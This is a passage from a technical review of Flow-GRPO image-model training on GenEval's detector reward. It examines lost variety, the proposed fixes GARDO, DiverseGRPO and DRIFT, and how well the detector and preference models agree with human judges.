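Each of the five DrawBench ratings scores a single picture, so a model that drew the same excellent picture on every seed would still score high on all five. The ratings therefore can't support the part of Flow-GRPO's claim that concerns variety.

Zhang and Liu measured variety in the checkpoint trained with the penalty. They took eight pictures for each of 200 GenEval prompts, used the same seeds for both models, and passed every picture through DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into vectors so that similar content gives similar vectors. For pictures with vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$, the distance is

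$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert},$$

and a prompt's variety is the average over all 28 pairs. Two identical pictures have a distance of 0.

Failed pictures inflate this measure because they fail in different ways; one may lack the tie, and another may have two dogs. A model that fails less often would therefore score lower even if its correct pictures were as varied as before, so Zhang and Liu repeated the calculation using only correct pictures, on the 127 prompts for which each model had at least three. The number of such prompts is in brackets.

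| Skill | All pictures, before | After | Correct pictures, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 (49) | 0.24 |
| Two objects | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.39 (20) | 0.25 |
| Counting | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.34 (8) | 0.20 |
| Colours | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 (9) | 0.22 |
| Position | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 (7) | 0.20 |
| Attribute binding | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.38 (34) | 0.27 |
| All prompts | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.34 (127) | 0.24 |

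Variety falls by 33% across all pictures and by 29% across correct ones, so having fewer failures explains little of the loss. The correct pictures have become more alike on every skill.

Position shows the largest fall across all pictures, from 0.39 to 0.22. On these prompts, the trained model draws the two objects well apart on a plain background, in nearly the same composition on every seed. Part of this fall comes from fewer failures, but how much is uncertain because the base model had enough correct pictures on only seven prompts. Training added the most new ability on position, which is also among the skills where the results look most uniform. This uniformity leaves less choice for someone who generates four pictures to pick from, though it doesn't matter to someone who needs only one correct picture.

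Results on other prompts are less clear. He and colleagues used the same formula on DrawBench with a newer network, DINOv3, and apparently multiplied the result by 100. Variety fell from 21.8 to 15.6 in their Flow-GRPO run without the penalty. It stayed at 21.7 in their run with the weak penalty, but that model had reached only 0.81 on GenEval. The public checkpoint's loss of variety may be mostly confined to prompts like GenEval's, or it may appear only as the score nears its maximum. Measuring that checkpoint's variety on DrawBench would help show which explanation is right.

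### Why staying close to the base model is not enough

One explanation for the loss of variety starts from the training objective. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, begin with the model that would best balance reward against the KL penalty. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the base model draws picture $x$ for prompt $c$, and $r$ is the reward, that ideal model draws $x$ with probability

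$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ magnifies small differences in reward. If a single picture has the highest reward, then as $\beta$ approaches zero the model draws only that picture. Mathematicians call such a distribution, with all its probability at one point, a Dirac delta.

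This argument fits rewards that rank every picture, but it fits GenEval's reward less well. Every picture that passes the strict rule earns exactly 1. For two pictures $x$ and $y$, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(x \mid c)}{\pi^*(y \mid c)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)-r(y,c)}{\beta}\right),$$

and when both are correct the last factor is 1. Suppose the base model draws a correct cow and horse in a field twice as often as in a stable. The ideal model would do the same, however small $\beta$ is. It would draw fewer wrong pictures, but its correct ones would be as varied as before. Yet Zhang and Liu found that variety among correct pictures fell by 29%. The objective itself doesn't require that loss, so it must arise from the way training approaches the objective.

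*Beyond the Dirac Delta* also describes how this can happen. Each update uses only pictures that the current model generates. Once a kind of picture becomes rare, it seldom appears in a group, so the reward and the penalty do little to restore it. Chance differences between early groups can therefore become permanent. In Zhang and Liu's account, each update also pulls nearby seeds towards a successful picture, so those seeds no longer produce their earlier pictures.

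Training also uses a noisy ten-step sampler. A layout with two large, separate objects is probably more likely than a crowded scene to pass despite that noise. Both earn a reward of 1 when they pass, so the two-object layout would earn more on average. That would favour the plain compositions that Zhang and Liu describe, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Another reason is the timing of the penalty. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated sets of pictures that shared their first denoising steps and were then denoised separately. The more steps the pictures shared, the more alike they were, and the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in similarity. Variety therefore arises mostly in the early steps, where Flow-GRPO's penalty is weakest. This fits the results for the public checkpoint, which kept its textures almost intact but lost much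 of its variety in composition.

### The purple bear

The two public checkpoints' average success rates under the strict rule are only 0.006 apart, but Zhang and Liu found a difference of more than 0.1 on 117 of the 553 prompts. The unpenalised model is better on 62 of these and worse on 55.

For the prompt "a purple bear", the model trained with the penalty still draws a purple toy, as the base model does, and the detector rejects it on every seed. The model trained without the penalty draws an animal and passes on all 32 seeds.

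The model could hardly have learned this from pictures of toys, because if the detector finds no bear in any of a group's 24 pictures, they all earn the same reward and the group has no effect on the weights. The change must have come from other prompts, perhaps those about brown or black bears, for which an animal is the more natural picture. The penalty discourages such a change because it alters how the model draws the word "bear" wherever it occurs. Zhang and Liu say that the model could overcome these failures but the penalty preserves them.

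"A purple bear" could mean a toy or an animal, so it is debatable whether the animal is a better answer. GenEval scores the toy as a complete failure and the animal as a complete success. Its score does not reflect that the 32 animals share a pale background and nearly the same composition, as do the unpenalised model's pictures for other prompts.

The table first lists the prompts on which the unpenalised model gained most over the penalised one, then all ten on which it fell more than 0.1 below the base model. Each number is how many of 32 pictures succeeded.

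| Prompt | Base model | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a red orange and a purple broccoli | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| an orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| a pink skateboard and a black train | 23 | 27 | 14 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a yellow fork | 29 | 32 | 21 |
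| a blue handbag and a white cell phone | 17 | 29 | 9 |
| a yellow suitcase and a brown bus | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| a black teddy bear | 31 | 32 | 24 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a toaster and an oven | 16 | 23 | 11 |
| a blue umbrella | 31 | 31 | 27 |

The gains are mostly on odd colours, while many of the losses are on ordinary requests such as a white sandwich or a yellow fork. The penalised model had improved on nine of the ten lost prompts. The unpenalised model also does much worse than the penalised one on a few prompts that the base model never solved in 128 attempts. For example, it succeeds on "a tie right of a baseball bat" 3 times in 32, compared with 30 for the penalised model.

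The prompt "a cow and a horse" shows how a loss of variety can lower a prompt's score. Without the penalty, the seeds all produce much the same composition, and the detector rejects it 29 times out of 32. When nearly every seed gives the same picture, a prompt tends to pass or fail as a whole, and generating more pictures helps little. These gains and losses cancel out across prompts, which is why the two models have the same GenEval score.

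### Keeping the score without the damage

He and colleagues designed GARDO to train as fast as an unpenalised run while keeping image quality and variety. It changes Flow-GRPO in three main ways.

The first is to apply the KL penalty only to suspicious pictures, which rank higher on the detector's reward than on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each picture, the program computes the share of the batch that the picture beats on the reward, then subtracts the average share that it beats on the other two scores. A picture that beats 80% of the batch on the reward but only 10% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward gets 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The penalty applies only to the pictures with the highest values, about 10% of them.

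The program also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model at least once every 100 updates, so the penalty limits sudden changes without keeping the model close to its starting point for the whole run.

Finally, GARDO rewards variety among good pictures. It multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3. If one correct picture is 0.30 from its nearest neighbour and another is 0.05 from its own, the first counts six times as much. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a wrong picture gains nothing by being unusual.

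The table compares runs of 2,000 steps on the GenEval task. The runs in the third and fourth rows don't divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD3.5-M) | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
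| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reaches 0.95 as quickly as the unpenalised run, with ratings close to the base model's and more variety than the base model had. However, training used the aesthetic score and ImageReward to choose which pictures to penalise, and DINOv3 to reward variety, so those columns aren't independent tests and are biased in GARDO's favour. On PickScore and HPSv3, which weren't used in training, GARDO ends slightly below the base model, but its HPSv3 drop is about 86% smaller than the unpenalised run's. The table has no run with the ordinary penalty that was trained until it reached 0.95, so it shows that GARDO is faster than that penalty but not that its final pictures are better.

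With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 0.95 in 400 steps and raised all the quality ratings above the base model's. But variety was only 14.6, compared with 21.8 for the base model. GARDO recovered little of the lost variety with DiffusionNFT, although it had more than restored it with Flow-GRPO.

*GRPO-Guard* instead corrects the clipping in Flow-GRPO. The paper compares the proxy score, which is the reward used in training, with a "gold score" used to check quality. Under Flow-GRPO, the gold score falls steadily as the proxy score rises, and images lose variety and detail and even follow the prompt less closely. With the corrected clipping, the gold score stays stable at a similar proxy score.

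DiverseGRPO strengthens the KL penalty in the early steps, where variety arises. It removes the noise variance from the penalty's formula and applies the new penalty only to the first four of ten steps. It also sorts each group into clusters of similar pictures and adds a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$ to each picture's reward, where $N$ is the size of the group and $n$ is the size of the picture's cluster. In tests with preference rewards, its pictures were about 14% to 19% more varied than those from Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty.

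The bonus would probably need adjusting for GenEval. In a group of 24, a picture in a cluster of four gets a bonus of $\sqrt{6} = 2.45$, and one in a cluster of 20 gets 1.10. At the published weight of 0.7, the difference adds 0.95 to the reward, almost as much as full credit on GenEval. An unusual picture of the wrong objects could then get almost as much reward as an ordinary correct one. GARDO avoids this by changing only positive advantages.

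*Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes a method called DRIFT, which also has three parts. First, it generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a closely related half, to keep extreme rewards from dominating the update. Second, it adds random noise to the encoded prompt, mostly in the early steps, to widen the range of layouts each prompt produces. Third, it rewards pictures that differ from the rest of their group. Across several reward models, the paper reports 4% to 81% more variety than competing methods at equal reward. However, discarding half the pictures could hinder learning on GenEval's hardest prompts. When only one picture in 24 has the requested arrangement, that picture is an outlier, and dropping it would remove the group's only example of the right layout.

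## Would people agree with the detector?

People might judge a particular picture differently from the detector, or they might agree with it and still prefer the base model's pictures to the trained model's. Two teams have measured how often people and the detector agree, but neither used pictures from a model trained on GenEval's reward. The evidence on preference is weaker because it comes from models that predict people's choices.

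### Agreement in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check 1,200 pictures. They chose 100 prompts and took four pictures per prompt from each of Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and a baseline web search. For each picture, five workers listed the objects they saw, gave the number, colours and realism of each requested object, and described the relative position of the two objects. They then rated how well the picture fit the prompt on a scale from 1 to 4.

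The table gives the share of cases in which the detector and a worker, or two workers, reached the same verdict.

| Skill | Detector and worker | Two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95% | 99% |
| Two objects | 80% | 87% |
| Counting | 82% | 90% |
| Colours | 81% | 85% |
| Position | 82% | 80% |
| Attribute binding | 80% | 85% |
| All | 83% | 88% |

On the 860 pictures where all five workers agreed, the detector agreed with them 91% of the time.

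Some agreement is due to chance. If most pictures are right, two judges who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On colours, the detector's kappa with the workers was 0.45, against 0.55 between workers. On attribute binding, the two values were 0.49 and 0.65. These are the skills on which the Flow-GRPO model still fails most, so some of its remaining failures may be pictures that people would accept.

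On position, the detector agreed with the workers slightly more often than the workers agreed with each other, and the workers often disagreed about the 2023 pictures. Ghosh and colleagues had chosen the margin in the position rule to fit these annotations, but cross-validation gave nearly the same agreement. Flow-GRPO gained most on position. The trained model draws the two objects well apart, which should make its pictures easier for both people and the detector to judge.

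The detector was already stricter than people. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.50 from the detector and 0.57 from the workers' judgments, and IF-XL scored 0.61 from the detector and 0.72 from the workers.

### Newer models

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated one picture for each of the 553 prompts, and six of the models generated a second set from longer, rewritten prompts. Three annotators answered "Does the image align with the prompt?" for each picture, and the majority answer was used. They judged separately whether the objects were well formed, so that they wouldn't mark down a correct picture for being ugly. All three annotators agreed on 85% of the pictures.

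The table gives the scores out of 100 for the original prompts. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Model | Detector | People | Gap | Gap with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
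| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 |

The detector scores the newer models 9 to 18 points lower than people do, and it also ranks them in the wrong order. It puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image behind both Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people put it first. With rewritten prompts, people accepted about 95% or more of the pictures from each of the four newest models, so Kamath and colleagues consider GenEval saturated.

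Flow-GRPO's 0.11 lead over GPT-4o is doubtful because the detector underrated Qwen-Image by the same amount. GPT-4o's image generator was not in the study, but correcting a similar error in its score would put it level with the trained model.

Kamath and colleagues call the widening gap benchmark drift and attribute it to the detector's training on MS COCO photographs. Dining tables in those photographs usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. Bagel draws a lone table, and the detector labels it "bench". Given the prompt "toothbrush above a bus", Bagel puts a toothbrush in the air over a bus, and the detector labels the toothbrush "bird", probably because toothbrushes in MS COCO appear in hands and bathrooms while birds appear in the sky. The colour check and the position rule also cause errors. For example, a suitcase correctly drawn under a table can fail because the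 two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

#### Did the detector get worse?

A widening gap doesn't prove that the detector makes more mistakes on newer pictures. It can wrongly reject only pictures that are right, and better models draw more of those. They also draw fewer wrong pictures for it to accept by mistake. Suppose the detector always rejects 13% of right pictures and accepts 13% of wrong ones. If people accept a share $h$ of a model's pictures, the gap is

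$$0.13\,h - 0.13\,(1-h) = 0.13\,(2h - 1).$$

The table's last column applies this formula. It comes within 1.5 points of the measured gap for six of the eight models, so most of the trend could arise with no change in the detector's error rates. FLUX.1-dev and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image have larger gaps than the formula predicts, by 4 and 6.5 points, which does suggest that the detector has particular trouble with their pictures. (The 13% is chosen to fit, and other pairs of error rates would fit about as well.)

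In the 2023 study, IF-XL's gap was 11 points, as large as Qwen-Image's in 2025. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, people accepted more pictures than the detector in one study and fewer in the other. The two teams asked different questions, and the wording evidently affects the human score, so comparisons within a single study are safer.

### An audit of rejected pictures

*EPIC* reviewed each picture the detector rejected. The paper's method checks a picture against the prompt and then edits it or draws a new one. With FLUX.2-Klein-9B as the image generator, the method scored 90.0 out of 100 on GenEval, and the detector rejected 227 pictures. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model that can process images, classified 190 of the 227 as satisfying the prompt.

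| Skill | Rejected by the detector | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |

If GPT-5.5 was right each time and the detector's acceptances were all correct, the score would rise from 90.0 to 98.4. This is an upper limit, since nobody audited the accepted pictures. The 84% is the share of this system's rejected pictures that GPT-5.5 accepted, not the detector's error rate on good pictures.

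People in the human study rejected 6.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures, while the detector rejected 24.6%, so people must have accepted at least 72% of the pictures the detector rejected.

However, GPT-5.5 cannot replace human judges. Kamath and colleagues asked three generations of the Qwen vision-language model whether pictures showed everything in their prompts. Each generation agreed well with people about images from generators released before it, but less well about images from later ones. Asking about one fact at a time reduced this drop in agreement.

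### Mistakes that training removes and mistakes that it multiplies

In an ordinary test, the detector's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out in the score. Training a model on the detector's decisions tends to increase the wrong acceptances and eliminate the wrong rejections.

The first column of numbers below shows invented shares for a hard prompt. The example assumes that training raises the accepted share to 96% without changing the proportions within the accepted pictures or within the rejected ones.

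| Picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the detector accepts it | 10% | 80% |
| Wrong, but the detector accepts it | 2% | 16% |
| Right, but the detector rejects it | 5% | 0.2% |
| Wrong, and the detector rejects it | 83% | 3.8% |

The detector's score rises by 0.84, from 0.12 to 0.96, while the score people give rises by 0.65, from 0.15 to 0.80. The detector is slightly too strict on this prompt before training and much too lenient afterwards. The share of pictures it wrongly accepts grows from 2% to 16%, which GenEval results would not show.

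Although wrong rejections nearly disappear during training, they make the measured gain larger than the real one, because some of the newly accepted pictures replace correct ones that the detector had rejected. They also push the model towards views that the detector recognizes. A model that loses reward for drawing a table without chairs will tend to add chairs, even if the prompt doesn't ask for them.

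The detector's past errors suggest that some adaptation of this kind took place. If the detector still rejected 13% of correct pictures, even a perfect model would score only 0.87. Flow-GRPO could reach 0.95 only if the detector wrongly rejected fewer pictures than that, wrongly accepted more, or both.

The detector may make fewer wrong rejections because the Flow-GRPO model learned to draw objects more clearly, rather than because it learned to exploit the detector. In one of *EPIC*'s comparisons, a vision-language model called NVILA picked the best of 32 FLUX.2-Klein-9B pictures for each prompt. The detector's score rose from 85.0 to 96.4, even though the detector played no part in the choice. So pictures that another judge rates as clearly right also tend to pass the detector.

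Wrong acceptances matter most for position, where correct pictures were rare before training. The only evidence that the base model could draw the layouts in its zero-coverage prompts is that the detector accepted 1.9% of further pictures, and a false acceptance rate of 2% would explain all of those. Zhang and Liu did not have human raters check those pictures or the trained model's successes.

With the fixed error rates above, a detector score of 0.63 corresponds to about 0.68 from people. By this rough estimate, people would see no improvement from training only if they rejected at least about 27% of all the trained model's pictures after the detector had accepted them. That is far more than anyone has found for other models, and the higher scores from different judges on T2I-CompBench++ are also evidence against it. A smaller share is quite possible. At 10%, the gain as judged by people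 would be about 0.17 to 0.22 instead of 0.32.

### Preference scores without people

A picture can match its prompt and still be one nobody would choose. *Flow-GRPO* reports that "human preference scores" improved after training on GenEval, but these scores come from preference models (PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), not from people. As Ghosh and colleagues pointed out, such models combine beauty, realism and fit to the prompt in one number, so a score can rise while the pictures look slightly worse.

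The reported improvement is also fragile. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) repeated Flow-GRPO's GenEval training for comparison with its own method. The table compares that run with the scores in *Flow-GRPO*.

| Measure | Base model | Published run | Repeated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval score | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
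| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 22.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 3.46 |

Only UnifiedReward is clearly above the base model in both runs. The base scores come from the original team, so part of the difference may be due to how the two teams measured.

Other papers on later methods use the same kind of evidence. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) uses PickScore to measure what it calls human preference alignment. Wan and colleagues report that training their discrete flow model on GenEval's reward, without a KL penalty, raised five automatic ratings on DrawBench but slightly lowered the aesthetic score.

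#### When preference models and people disagree

*EPIC* checks this directly by having both preference models and people judge its pictures. On DrawBench's 200 prompts, ImageReward scores fell from 1.21 for the plain generator to 1.04 for EPIC, and HPSv3 scores fell from 11.01 to 10.61. The team then asked 25 volunteers to compare pictures without knowing which method had made them. The volunteers judged visual quality and fit to the prompt separately, and could call a tie.

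Counting ties as half, EPIC's pictures won 51.3% of the quality comparisons with the plain generator (95% range 47.7% to 55.0%) and 54.1% of the comparisons on fit to the prompt. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests. People showed no clear preference even though ImageReward had dropped by 0.17, which is close in size to Flow-GRPO's published rise of 0.16.

Larger differences can go unnoticed too. EPIC scored 2.5 points higher on HPSv3 than T2I-Copilot, another refinement method, but won only 52.0% of the quality comparisons, again within the range of chance. More ratings might have revealed a small preference, and EPIC changes pictures differently from reinforcement learning. Still, small changes in these scores are weak evidence of what people would choose. The evidence of damage in the unpenalised Flow-GRPO models is stronger, because noise and blurred backgrounds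 are visible in their pictures.

### The missing comparison

A limited search of preprints found no study in which people compared a GenEval-trained model with its base model, though the search may have missed one.

The closest study, *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), covers flow models trained with a different reward, for rendering text. It reports human choices between the models' pictures, with separate questions about the text and the visual quality. The only annotator was one of the paper's authors.

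*PE-OPSD* (2026) has a better study design but tests a different kind of model, one trained to draw from a short prompt as well as it would from an expanded one. Three assessors who had passed a qualification test compared pairs of pictures for all 800 GenEval 2 prompts. They did not know which method had made which picture, and the pictures were randomly assigned to the left or right side. They chose the picture that fit the prompt better and, separately, the more appealing one.

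A study of Flow-GRPO could combine these methods to test the detector's verdicts. It would take one picture per GenEval prompt from the base model and from each of the two public checkpoints, one trained with the KL penalty and one without. Three people would judge every picture, including those the detector accepts, using Kamath and colleagues' two questions. The instructions would have to specify whether a picture with two benches satisfies "a photo of a bench", since the official and strict rules differ on this.

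That makes 4,977 judgments, which would cost about $3,000 at the 60 cents each that Ghosh and colleagues paid in 2023. If people rejected 5% of the pictures that the detector accepts from a trained model, the study would measure that share to within about two percentage points. The margin for position alone would be about four points, so the study would need more pictures for that skill, preferably from prompts that the base model almost never solved.

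To test preference, people would see pictures from the base model and the trained model side by side, made with the same prompt and seed. Half of the prompts could come from GenEval and half from a broader set such as DrawBench. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares the same public checkpoint with its base model, has a useful set between these two, with harder combinations of the familiar objects that are not in the training file. With 600 ratings for each comparison, as in *EPIC*, the result would be accurate to about four percentage points. Analysing the pairs in which both pictures are right would separate visual appeal from correctness.

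People comparing one picture from each model would still miss the loss of variety. To judge variety, they would have to see four pictures from each model at once and choose the set they would rather pick from.
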